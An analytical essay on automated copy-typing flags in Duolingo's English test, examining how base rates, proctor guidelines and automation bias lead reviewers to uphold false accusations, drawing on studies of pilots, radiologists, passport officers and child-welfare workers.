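The detector flags 80 of the 100 people who copy-type and 99 of the 9,900 who don't. More than half of the 179 flags are therefore false, even though the detector wrongly flags only one honest person in a hundred. Its precision is 80 out of 179, or 45%.

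Suppose that proctors uphold correct flags as often as they upheld genuine ones in the experiment, and false flags as often as they upheld planted ones. The table also shows the result if 5% of test takers copy-type, in which case the detector produces 400 correct flags and 95 false ones.

| Assumed share who copy-type | Guidelines | Correct flags upheld | False flags upheld | Honest people among those with upheld flags |
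|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Original | 73 of 80 | 50 of 99 | 40% |
| 1% | Revised | 70 of 80 | 29 of 99 | 29% |
| 5% | Original | 364 of 400 | 48 of 95 | 12% |
| 5% | Revised | 348 of 400 | 28 of 95 | 7% |

At a base rate of 1%, the revised guidelines spare about 21 honest people and miss about 3 more copy-typers, an exchange few people would object to. At 5%, they spare about 20 and miss about 16 more, which is a much harder choice. The number of honest people spared hardly changes because almost everyone is honest in both cases, but the number of missed copy-typers grows with the amount of copying. Above a base rate of about 6%, the additional missed copy-typers would outnumber the honest people spared.

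A company therefore can't judge a change to its guidelines from rejection rates alone. It needs an estimate of how many people cheat, and it has to decide how many missed cases of cheating it will accept to prevent one false accusation.

### How many genuine flags could be false

The experiment's results make the 1% version of the example unlikely for Duolingo's exam. If 99 of 179 flags were false and proctors rejected half of the false ones, they would reject at least 28% of the flags the AI actually raised. Under the original guidelines, they rejected 9%. The 5% version comes much closer, since rejecting half of its false flags would mean rejecting at least just under 10% of all flags.

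The same reasoning gives an upper limit on the share of genuine flags that are false, if proctors reject real false alarms at the same rate as planted flags. Under the original guidelines, they rejected 50% of planted flags and 9% of genuine ones. At most 18% of the genuine flags can therefore have been false, because rejecting half of that 18% would account for all of the rejections. Under the revised guidelines, they rejected 71% and 13%, which again gives a limit of about 18%.

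The match between the two limits affects how to read the trade-off that Belzak and colleagues describe. If 18% of genuine flags were false in both periods, and proctors upheld every correct flag, then the rise in rejections from 9% to 13% would consist entirely of false alarms, and the revised guidelines would have let no additional copy-typers through. Proctors are unlikely to uphold every correct flag, however, so some of the additional rejections were probably missed copy-typers.

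But the limit of 18% depends on proctors treating real false alarms like planted flags. If real false alarms are more convincing than planted flags, there could be many more of them. In the 1% version of the example, proctors who rejected only 9% of all flags would reject at most 16, so they would uphold at least 83 of the 99 false ones. A low rejection rate for genuine flags is reassuring only if the detector is precise, because with an imprecise detector it means that review protects very few honest people.

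### How wrong decisions affect the detector

Companies may also use proctors' decisions to evaluate the detector. The simplest method is to count every upheld flag as correct and every rejected flag as false. In the 1% version of the example, proctors under the original guidelines uphold 73 correct flags and 50 false ones, about 122 of 179 before rounding. The detector's precision then appears to be 68% when it is 45%. Its false-positive rate appears to be about 0.6% instead of 1%, because the records contain only about 57 rejected flags.

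Under the revised guidelines, apparent precision falls to 55%. That is closer to the truth, but a manager who looked only at the records would think the detector had become worse. Someone could misread Duolingo's real figures in the same way, because proctors went from upholding 91% of genuine flags to 87%, and nothing in the experiment suggests the detector had changed.

The errors can do more lasting harm when engineers train a new version of the detector on these records, because each honest person whose flag a proctor upheld becomes an example of copy-typing. If many of these people type in long, steady runs, the new detector learns to associate steady typing with cheating even more strongly and flags more people like them. Testing the new version won't expose the problem if the test data come from the same records, since each repeated mistake will match a recorded decision and count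 as correct.

Ortmann Lee describes this as a vicious cycle in which a system logs rubber-stamped decisions as truth, the model becomes more confident, and reviewers have even less reason to question it. She presents it as a general danger and gives no evidence that it has happened with copy-typing. If it did, it might affect Chinese test takers more than Western ones, because proctors in Study 1 upheld far more planted flags on the Chinese test takers. If proctors treated real false alarms similarly, the records would wrongly label a disproportionate number of Chinese test takers as cheats. A detector trained on those records could learn to treat typing habits common among them as signs of copying.

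A proctor's correct decision can also be wrong as feedback for a detector. Ortmann Lee gives an example from Duolingo, whose software used to alert proctors that it had detected headphones and prompt them to decide whether to flag the session. When the test taker was wearing a hearing aid, the fair answer was "no", but as feedback for the detector, "no" wrongly meant that nothing in the picture resembled headphones. Duolingo now treats whether the picture showed what the detector reported and whether the test taker broke a rule as separate questions.

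When a proctor rejects a copy-typing flag because the video shows nothing suspicious, she has too little evidence to penalise the test taker, who may still have copied the answer. If engineers record her decision as a detector error, they will label people who copied without leaving a visible trace as honest typists, and the next detector will be worse at catching them.

Records of reviewed flags also contain little information about cheating that nobody noticed. When Shih and colleagues planned an evaluation of their gaze tool, they had no verified record of when test takers looked away. They proposed to collect every moment marked by a proctor alone, by the software alone, or by a proctor using the software, and have a group of proctors vote on each one. They acknowledge that this method can overstate the share of suspicious moments that each of the three finds, because moments missed by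 all three would never be voted on. Similarly, the 20 copy-typers whom the detector misses in the 1% example will enter the records as honest unless a proctor catches them.

More votes from proctors can't solve this, because the votes depend on the same recordings. Shih and colleagues suggest using calibrated cameras in a controlled setting to measure where test takers really look. Belzak and colleagues recommend using simulated or confirmed cases of misconduct. For copy-typing, researchers could ask volunteers to compose some answers and copy others under exam conditions, so they would know which flags were correct before any proctor saw them. However, volunteers told to copy may not hide it as carefully as someone whose university place depends on the result.

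## Why experienced reviewers uphold false alarms

Ortmann Lee blames automation bias for the planted flags that proctors upheld. *Automation Bias* (1998), an early study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, defines the term as errors of omission and commission that result from using automated cues as a shortcut in place of careful checking. This definition covers both the errors and their cause. One objection to Ortmann Lee's account is that if we have only observed proctors upholding false flags, the term renames that observation without explaining it.

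The term still makes a testable claim, which is that people make errors with an automated aid that they wouldn't make without it. Researchers can test this by giving people the same task with and without the aid. A difference in errors would show that the aid matters, even if nobody knew why. But a company that wants to fix the problem needs to know why, because a proctor who overestimates the detector needs different help from one who fears blame for missing a cheat. At least five causes could lead an experienced proctor to uphold a false flag, and several may affect the same decision.

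### Learned trust in the detector

If most of the flags a proctor has seen were right, she has good reason to take the next one seriously. Bayes' rule shows how good the reason is:

odds of copying after the flag = odds before the flag × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

In the earlier example with 10,000 sessions, the sensitivity is 80% and the false-positive rate is 1%, so a flag multiplies the odds of copy-typing by 80. If 5% of test takers copy-type, a flag raises the odds from 1:19 to about 4.2:1, which is a probability of 81%.

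The recording should then change the odds. Suppose the video shows nothing suspicious for 60% of the honest people whom the detector flags and for 20% of the copy-typers. A clean recording then divides the odds of copy-typing by three, to a probability of 58%. A proctor who finds nothing and still thinks the test taker probably copied is reasoning correctly. But if only 1% of test takers copy-type, the same flag and clean recording leave a probability of 21%, and she would be wrong to think the test taker probably copied.

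Even a correct suspicion may not justify upholding the flag. A reviewer who weighs the two possible mistakes should uphold it only if the probability of copying is higher than

cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed cheat)

If a false accusation is five times as bad as a missed cheat, accusing a student is justified only if the probability of cheating is above 83%. In the example with 5% copy-typers, the flag alone raises the probability to just under that level, and a clean recording lowers it well below. A proctor defers too much to the detector if she overestimates its precision, or if a clean recording doesn't lower her estimate. She also defers too much if she estimates the probability correctly but accuses students when it is too low to justify the risk of a false accusation.

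Experience may not correct a proctor's overestimate of the detector, because she seldom learns that a flag she upheld was false. She will probably remember it as another case the detector got right. Under the original guidelines, proctors upheld 91% of genuine flags, so a proctor who judged the detector by her own decisions would think it was right 91% of the time, whatever its real precision.

Some evidence suggests that trust leads people to accept wrong advice. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that was sometimes wrong. In their first experiment, when participants asked the chatbot and got a wrong answer, those whose trust in AI was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following it. However, participants answered the trust questions after the puzzles, so their answers may partly reflect what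 they had just done.

If trust in the detector affects how proctors judge planted flags, a proctor who has recently caught it making mistakes should reject more of those flags. Trust could also make existing prejudice worse, because a flag adds to the suspicion a proctor already has. Suppose she believes that 1% of Western test takers copy-type and 5% of Chinese ones do. With the detector in the example, the same flag would leave her 45% sure that a Western test taker had copied and 81% sure that a Chinese one had. Nobody measured whether Duolingo's proctors hold such beliefs, but they are one possible reason identical flags led to large differences between nationalities in Study 1.

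### Reading ambiguous behaviour as confirmation

A copy-typing flag sends the proctor to a specific moment already suspecting that the test taker is copying. An honest test taker may look down, lean forward or stop typing at that moment. The proctor would probably think nothing of this without the flag, but after seeing the flag, it can look like reading from hidden notes.

Both versions of the guidelines direct proctors to the flagged part of the video and count "unusual body movements" and "irregular eye movements" as suspicious. A proctor would have to compare the flagged moment with the rest of the session to know what is unusual for that person. Suppose that 80% of flagged segments with copying contain an eye movement that a proctor could call irregular, and so do 60% of those without copying. Finding one is then very weak evidence, because it multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.33.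 Yet a proctor who accepts it as corroboration will uphold 60% of the false flags while believing that she has followed the rules.

People can also misremember what they saw. In the study by Mosier and colleagues, pilots who explained their decisions were likely to "remember" cues they had expected but that had not been there. A proctor might also recall a sideways glance she never saw, although pilots' memories of a simulated flight are only indirect evidence of this.

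In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested the related idea that people notice contrary evidence but discount it in favour of a computer. She asked 70 students to imagine flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated that the other was failing. The students made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, and each time they read how reliable the computer and the gauges were. Skitka scored a choice as +1 if it followed the computer and −1 if it followed the gauges. The average was 0.01, and students generally followed the more reliable source. She concluded that people who act on wrong automated advice usually fail to look at the other evidence, rather than looking at it and giving it too little weight.

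This counts against the idea that people generally prefer a computer's information. It is weaker evidence against confirmation in exam review, because the students read in the text what the gauges showed and had nothing to interpret, whereas a proctor has to decide what a glance means.

If confirmation is a major cause, proctors should uphold planted flags mostly on recordings with a lot of glances and movement, and should be able to point to the moment that convinced them. The effect might also depend on who is in the video. According to Belzak and colleagues, 46% of the proctors come from the Americas, 24% from Europe and only 13% from Asia. They suggest that this mismatch with the test takers may contribute to the differences between nationalities. A proctor who expects more cheating from Chinese test takers could interpret a glance as reading when a Chinese test taker makes it and as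 thinking when someone else does, though the experiment didn't test this.

### A criterion that repeated the detector's finding

A proctor who cited irregular typing under the original guidelines counted the detector's own evidence twice. In the example with 1% copy-typers, a flagged student has a 45% probability of copying. If the proctor treats irregular typing as a separate sign that is five times as common among copy-typers, she multiplies the odds by five and arrives at 80%, although she has learned nothing new.

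Watching someone type can still be useful because the second camera may show them looking to the side before each burst of typing, which the keystroke data can't capture. But the guidelines list eye movements as a separate kind of evidence.

The criterion caused another problem with planted flags, because the detector had found nothing wrong with the typing in these sessions. A proctor who upheld a planted flag on this ground may have inferred from the flag that the typing was irregular, or she may have watched the typing and misunderstood what she saw. Honest composition is uneven, so "irregular" describes it at least as well as it describes copying.

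After Duolingo removed this criterion, the share of planted flags that proctors upheld fell from 50% in Study 1 to 29% in Study 2, as expected if they had relied on it. But the company changed other parts of the guidelines at the same time, for example by adding the presence of an external resource to the list of suspicious signs, so the removal may not explain the whole drop. Even if it does, the planted flags that proctors still upheld in Study 2 need another explanation, unless proctors continued to use typing as evidence.

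The circular criterion could also explain part of the rise in rejected genuine flags, from 9% to 13%. Some of the flags that proctors upheld under the original guidelines may have been supported only by the typing. The revised guidelines require proctors to reject such flags, even when they are correct.

### Saved effort

Proctors can save time by not watching the recording carefully, but this leads to false accusations only when upholding a flag is easier than rejecting it. Under the original guidelines, a proctor could uphold a flag just by citing the typing. The revised guidelines require her to cite something visible in the video, so a proctor in a hurry might find it easier to reject the flag, which could let cheats through.

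In a classic flight simulator study, *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) compared people who had a computer to monitor the system and recommend actions with people who had only their instruments. Skitka's report to NASA gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and gauges. Over eight sessions of about eight minutes each, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced these events. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

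The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Both groups faced the same events, so this is good evidence that the aid made people less watchful. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the instrument readings. Students followed 3.92 of these six instructions on average, or about 65%. Nearly half followed five or six, and only one student followed none.

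The aid's wrong instructions correspond to false flags, but the experiment had no comparison group for them, since people without an aid can't follow its advice. This makes it less certain how often students would have pressed the wrong button without the aid's advice. They probably wouldn't have done so often, because the instruments gave them no reason to.

Saving effort explains these errors better than overestimating the aid does, particularly because the joystick task needed constant attention. The aid's instructions were right 94% of the time, but students on average thought they were right about 82% of the time. They also knew that the instruments never failed, so they should have followed the instruments whenever the two disagreed. Students who said that the aid let them offload responsibility made more of these errors (a correlation of 0.66), but they answered this question at the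 end and may have been explaining their own behaviour.

Relying on the aid also worked fairly well. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Someone who relies on the aid to save effort will do well by most measures, because the errors are concentrated in the few cases where the aid is wrong.

Shaw and Nave study a similar tendency with a chatbot and call it "cognitive surrender", adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants, including a small additional online sample, and used seven puzzles in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Without telling them, the researchers randomly set it to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation.

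Shaw and Nave report that people accepted wrong answers 80% of the time in their first experiment, which had 359 participants in a university laboratory, 238 of them with access to the chatbot. The rate was 73% across all three experiments, which included a condition in which money and feedback made people more careful.

| Experiment | Condition | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No time limit or reward | 80% |
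| 2 | No time limit | 75% |
| 2 | 30 seconds per puzzle | 72% |
| 3 | No reward or feedback | 80% |
| 3 | Reward and feedback | 58% |
| All three | Combined | 73% |

These percentages count only puzzles on which the participant consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. In the first experiment, participants consulted it on 53% of the puzzles for which it would give a wrong answer, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of all such puzzles.

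Even that figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have made the same mistake alone. Participants without the chatbot solved only 46% of the puzzles, and the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of first. Participants with access to the chatbot solved 32% when it was wrong, about 14 percentage points fewer. If the entire drop came from puzzles on which people consulted it, the chatbot changed about 27% of those answers from right to wrong, which is a serious effect but much smaller than 80%.

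The third experiment, with 450 people, provides the best evidence that saving effort was part of the cause. Some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers they had asked the chatbot for, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed correct answers slightly more often (92% versus 88%). Their d′, a measure of how well they distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. They had become better at telling when the chatbot was wrong, not just more suspicious of it, which suggests that others could have done so too if they had tried harder.

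But the feedback also showed participants that following the chatbot could lead to a wrong answer, so they may have trusted it less as well as tried harder, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The participants were also solving puzzles and could ignore the chatbot, whereas a proctor receives a flag whether she wants it or not and makes a decision about a real person.

If saving effort explains much of the Duolingo result, proctors should have spent less time on the planted flags they upheld than on those they rejected, and should have upheld more of them when they were busy. Belzak and colleagues don't report review times or workloads. A company that records how long each proctor watches could easily compare these times, although a long review would not rule out confirmation bias.

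### Unequal blame

A proctor can also uphold a flag because she worries more about missing a cheater than about accusing an honest test taker. If she rejects the flag and the test taker turns out to have cheated, the record will show that she overruled a warning. If she upholds a false flag, the test taker may appeal, but she can cite the detector's result in her defense, so she may still feel safer upholding it.

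Under the formula for weighing the two errors, if a proctor expects a missed cheat to hurt her twice as much as a false accusation, she serves her own interest by upholding any flag that is more than 33% likely to be right. A company that considers false accusations five times as bad as missed cheats would want her to wait for 83%. In the example with 5% copy-typers, a flag is 58% likely to be right after a clean recording, so she would uphold it against the company's wishes even if she judged the evidence correctly.

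Professional tennis offers evidence that experts change their decisions when the consequences of their mistakes change. From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge an official's call using Hawk-Eye, a camera system that reconstructs where the ball landed. If Hawk-Eye contradicted the call, the stadium saw the correction on a big screen. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2026) compares 109 men's matches from before this change with 589 from after it. Hawk-Eye had already recorded where the balls landed in the earlier matches, so officials' mistakes can be identified in both periods.

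If officials wrongly called a ball in during a rally, the correction settled who had won the point. If they wrongly called it out, the call stopped play, and the umpire had to decide whether to award the point or replay it, which could start another argument. After the change, officials wrongly called balls in more often and wrongly called them out less often. Among balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the share wrongly called in rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. Among balls up to 20 mm inside it, the share wrongly called out fell by 4.1 points. Overall accuracy on balls within 100 mm of the line didn't get worse.

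After a call was publicly reversed during a match, the officials also became less likely to make the same kind of mistake on later close calls, especially if they had wrongly called a ball out. This fits the idea that they particularly wanted to avoid another disputed ruling.

The evidence has limits even for tennis. Tournaments did not adopt the system at random, and when Almog and colleagues counted only tournaments observed both with and without it, their main measure of the shift fell from 14.5 to 10.2 percentage points. With so few tournaments, chance could explain the smaller figure. An earlier version of the study, *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), emphasised the psychological burden of AI oversight. In the later version, they consider embarrassment, pressure from supervisors, learning and the wish to avoid disputes, and conclude that the data can't separate their effects.

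The officials also made their calls before they saw what Hawk-Eye had recorded. The study therefore supports the claim that experts tend to avoid the mistake that has worse consequences for them, but it can't show that they follow a machine's suggestions in order to protect themselves. As evidence for that, Almog and colleagues cite a 2026 study of bail decisions by Albright. She found that lenient recommendations affected judges' decisions even when the information about the defendant's risk stayed the same, possibly because the recommendation protected a judge's reputation if the decision went wrong.

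Skitka found a similar tendency in another imagined scenario, in which she asked 61 students whether to shut down a nuclear reactor when the computer and the gauges disagreed about whether it was overheating. They tended to shut it down whichever source had reported the problem, especially when failing to act could release radioactivity. Proctors may feel the same way about a possible cheat. But when Skitka asked students whether to stop a car that might have engine trouble, they no longer preferred to act if stopping meant getting out in a dangerous neighbourhood. A proctor who thinks about what an accusation does to an honest person may likewise be less inclined to uphold a doubtful flag.

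Belzak and colleagues don't say how managers respond to missed cheats and false accusations, so it is unclear which mistake Duolingo's proctors fear more. If they feared missing a cheat, the revised guidelines would have helped by giving them a rule to cite when they rejected a flag. That would explain why they rejected more flags, both planted and genuine, but so would lower trust in the detector.

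### What the Duolingo results can separate

The results are most informative about rubber-stamping, or upholding flags without looking. A proctor who does this will uphold flags for every nationality. In Study 1, the typical proctor upheld 32% of planted flags on Western test takers, so if rubber-stamping was equally common for all groups, it made up at most about 32% of reviews. Proctors upheld 50% of all planted flags, so they upheld at least 18% of them for some other reason. By the same calculation, rubber-stamping made up at most 13% of reviews in Study 2.

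These limits are rough, because Study 1 included only 25 Western test takers. They would also be wrong if proctors looked less carefully at recordings of people they already distrusted. Still, saving effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it doesn't easily explain why proctors upheld 82% of the planted flags on Chinese test takers but only 32% of those on Western ones.

Trust, confirmation bias and fear of blame are much harder to tell apart. A proctor who trusts the detector needs less evidence from the recording, and so does one who is afraid of missing a cheater. Confirmation bias makes every flagged recording look more suspicious, whether or not the test taker copied. In signal detection theory, this has the same effect as lowering the threshold, so all three appear as a lower criterion (c). The revised guidelines could have reduced any of the three.

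The experiment also had no group that reviewed the same sessions without a flag. If such a group had found copying in 10 of every 100 cleared sessions, the flag would account for only 40 of the 50 wrongly upheld in Study 1. The comparison could also help explain the differences between nationalities by showing whether proctors judge Chinese test takers more harshly even without a flag or only when a flag prompts them to.

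Researchers could measure the flag's effect with an unflagged group, but they would need further variations to separate the causes. They could flag a specific moment in some sessions and attach a general warning about the whole recording to others. If proctors upheld the specific flags more often, that would favour confirmation over trust as the explanation, because both kinds would come from the same detector. To test for fear of blame, researchers could tell some proctors that a colleague would take responsibility for the final decision and see whether they rejected more of the planted flags.

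## Whether expertise protects: evidence from other professions

Much of the evidence on the causes of automation bias comes from students and volunteers with no training in the tasks they were given. Proctors have training and experience, so studies of pilots, radiologists, passport officers and child-welfare workers are a better guide to whether experience helps people catch a machine's mistakes.

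### Pilots and a false fire warning

Mosier and colleagues tested airline pilots used to "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. In what appears to be the same experiment, described in Aviation Today (2000), pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400, and the alert system falsely signaled an engine fire. Almost all of the pilots shut down an engine, even though they had been reminded while preparing for the flights that five other indicators of an engine fire were available.

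The experiment had no group that flew without the false message, but it seems unlikely that a pilot would shut down a healthy engine without one. Nearly all the pilots made the error, so differences in experience among them can't have protected many of them.

The pilots' behaviour was partly reasonable, because ignoring a real fire risks everyone on board, while an airliner can keep flying with one engine shut down. Pilots also have to act quickly. Because proctors have more time, the pilots' near-total failure probably overstates how often proctors would fail.

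The researchers also tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. Careful people may be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that a company can produce the same effect by telling its staff that the decision is theirs.

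### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the categories of BI-RADS, a standard system for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a category supposedly suggested by an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

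*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that published the study, reports that radiologists were less accurate when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. The most experienced group averaged more than 15 years of experience but had only five members.

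These falls overstate the harm of wrong suggestions, because nobody read the mammograms without a suggestion for comparison. If an experienced radiologist working alone chose the right category 65% of the time, a correct suggestion would add 17 points to her accuracy and a wrong one would take away about 19, roughly half of the measured difference. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) adds that the AI was simulated and that the percentages can't carry over directly to practice.

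Experience helped most when the suggested category was too high, the error closest to a false cheating flag. On the researchers' scale, the average bias towards such suggestions was 4.0 in the least experienced group, 2.4 in the middle group and 1.2 in the most experienced.

A more recent experiment used false alarms from commercial software. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), Kim, Schramm and colleagues asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst, on 20 brain scans. The software had marked at least one harmless structure as an aneurysm on ten of the scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with the software's markings and once without, at least four weeks apart. When they used the software, they had to look at its markings first. The researchers had shown them five correct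 examples beforehand to build trust.

The table compares the two experiments. The figures from Kim and colleagues are the share of false findings where a radiologist said an aneurysm was "certainly not present".

| Experience | Dratsch and colleagues: correct category, right suggestion | Dratsch and colleagues: correct category, wrong suggestion | Kim and colleagues: false finding ruled out, without AI | Kim and colleagues: false finding ruled out, with AI |
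|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| High | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

The least experienced radiologists in Munich, residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of 30 false findings with the software and 9 without it. The most experienced, who had at least four years in the specialty, recommended one for 6 with the software and 8 without it. This experienced group also read each scan about a quarter faster with the software, so a short review time alone doesn't show that someone has stopped thinking.

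The experiment had three radiologists in each group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect on the most experienced. Still, they plausibly resisted the false alarms because they recognised what caused them. The software had mistaken loops in blood vessels and other normal structures for aneurysms, and a neuroradiologist has seen many of these structures. To reject a false copy-typing flag in the same way, a proctor would have to know what kinds of honest typing trigger the detector.

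Two of these radiologists also said they would feel compelled to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons, even if they personally doubted it. Kim and colleagues report that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of such a finding, and that the radiologist then has to justify disagreeing with it. Expertise can't prevent this kind of deference, because the expert already suspects the AI is wrong.

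Small errors are harder to catch. For *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms between March and June 2024, first alone and later with AI. The researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category, which made them wrong but still plausible, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. The radiologists showed automation bias in 36% of these cases, and the least experienced were the most susceptible. But there were only two radiologists at each level of experience, so one unusually trusting radiologist could have produced that difference.

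Experienced readers of mammograms did better with false alarms. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI. The researchers had chosen many cases that the AI got wrong, including 14 cancers it missed and 14 women without cancer whose images it marked as suspicious.

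When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. But when the AI raised a false alarm, their specificity, the share of healthy women they correctly cleared, rose from 21% to 39%. In these cases, the professionals missed more cancers with the AI but raised fewer false alarms, the kind of error that matters most for an honest test taker.

Even with the AI, the readers wrongly judged most of these healthy women to need further tests, so these results don't show that experienced people simply see through false alarms. The readers did even worse without the AI, probably because images that software gets wrong are often hard for people too. They always used the AI on their second reading, so practice may also have contributed to the improvement.

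The AI's scores may have helped as well. The AI marked every region it scored 10 or higher out of 100. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, shows one normal mammogram with marks scored 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it when they worked alone, and two did so with the AI. A low score may have reassured readers who were already worried about the same spot. A proctor can't get this reassurance from a cheating flag that has no score.

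### Passport officers and proposed matches

Face recognition in passport offices resembles exam review, because software flags a possible match and a person decides whether it is real. *Improving face identification with specialist teams* describes how this works in Australia. The software compares the photograph on each new application with those of existing passport holders and lists the most similar faces. An officer then checks whether any of them belongs to the applicant, since a match could mean that the applicant is using a false identity.

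In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) measured how accurately people check the lists of possible matches that the software produces. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adults and more than 60% of those for children. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students.

The officers are also poor at matching faces without the software, so their failure doesn't prove that they deferred to it. In an earlier study, *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), officers compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to length of experience or training.

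Experiments with volunteers show the effect of wrong labels more directly. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (2025) describes one in which a fictitious algorithm labelled pairs of faces. The labels were wrong for a fifth of the pairs, and people tended to follow the labels even after the researchers told them not to.

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), a label of "same" or "different" changed how confident volunteers were that two faces matched. It shifted their threshold for judging a match but did not reduce their ability to tell faces apart. Labels said to come from a person had the same effect as those from a computer, although the volunteers said they trusted people less at this task. If this applies to proctors, a false flag from a colleague could mislead them as much as one from the detector, so replacing the software with a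 human first reviewer wouldn't solve the problem.

### When professionals overruled the machine

The strongest evidence that professionals can catch errors in real work comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the call workers who decide which reports of neglect or maltreatment the county should investigate. From August 2016, a tool gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on administrative records about the family. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the tool also labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", which meant a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

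A technical fault caused the tool to calculate some scores from incorrect data. The researchers later worked out what each score should have been and compared the call workers' decisions when the scores were correct and when they were incorrect. This was a rare opportunity, since deliberately giving the workers wrong scores would have been unethical.

Workers often noticed when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the others. Cases that should have carried the mandatory label were about as likely to be investigated whether the displayed score was very low or high.

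Workers were much less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those that received it by mistake. In signal detection terms, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.24, far below the 1.34 that the Duolingo experiment suggests for proctors under the original guidelines.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the call workers. Many of the errors were small, so a case with a wrong label might have fallen just short of the limit and deserved an investigation anyway. The true score is also only the tool's own prediction from the right data, whereas the planted flags had no basis. But the study is often encouraging because the workers were mainly good at spotting danger that the tool underestimated, and that reason doesn't apply to false accusations.

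The reverse happened in the British mammogram study, where readers handled false alarms better than misses. The difference may come from what other information the professionals have. A call worker who sees a low score has also heard an allegation of harm, which gives her a reason to distrust the score. When the AI misses a tumour, the radiologist has no similar warning and has to find it alone.

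Swedish radiologists rejected a large majority of the alarms that only the AI raised in routine screening. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial at Capio St Göran Hospital in Stockholm, two radiologists and an AI system read each mammogram from about 55,000 women, according to the trade publication DOTmed. If any reader flagged a mammogram, radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman for further tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged, compared with 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged.

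The radiologists may have been too sceptical of the AI. Of the women recalled after a flag from the AI alone, 22% had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those recalled after a flag from one radiologist alone. Some of that gap must come from selection, because radiologists who recall only a few women will choose those with the most worrying images. Multiplying the recall rate by the cancer rate among recalled women removes this problem, because it gives the share of all flags that led to a cancer diagnosis. That share was about 1.0% for AI-only flags and 0.5% for flags from a single radiologist. The AI's flags were at least as informative as a radiologist's, but led to a recall only a third as often.

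A 2026 trial of a chatbot that prepares reports for specialist doctors also found no sign of blind copying. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had received these reports with those of doctors who hadn't, and found them nearly indistinguishable. But the researchers had not planted errors in the reports, so the doctors may have had little to correct. The result is therefore better evidence about whether they kept their own way of working than about whether they would catch a mistake.

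### Advice that fits what people already believe

Professionals may also follow a machine's advice when it suits their expectations or preferences and overrule it when it doesn't. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who study decisions in the public sector, call this selective adherence. It differs from automation bias, which is a tendency to follow the machine's advice in general.

Court decisions provide some evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research on judges in Maryland who received sentencing recommendations that sometimes contained human errors. The judges tended to follow recommendations that were mistakenly lenient towards violent offenders, but discounted those that were mistakenly harsh. They also cite a 2019 working paper by Albright on bail in Kentucky, where judges overrode a risk assessment tool's ratings of low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for white ones.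 This contributed to a wider racial gap in who went to jail.

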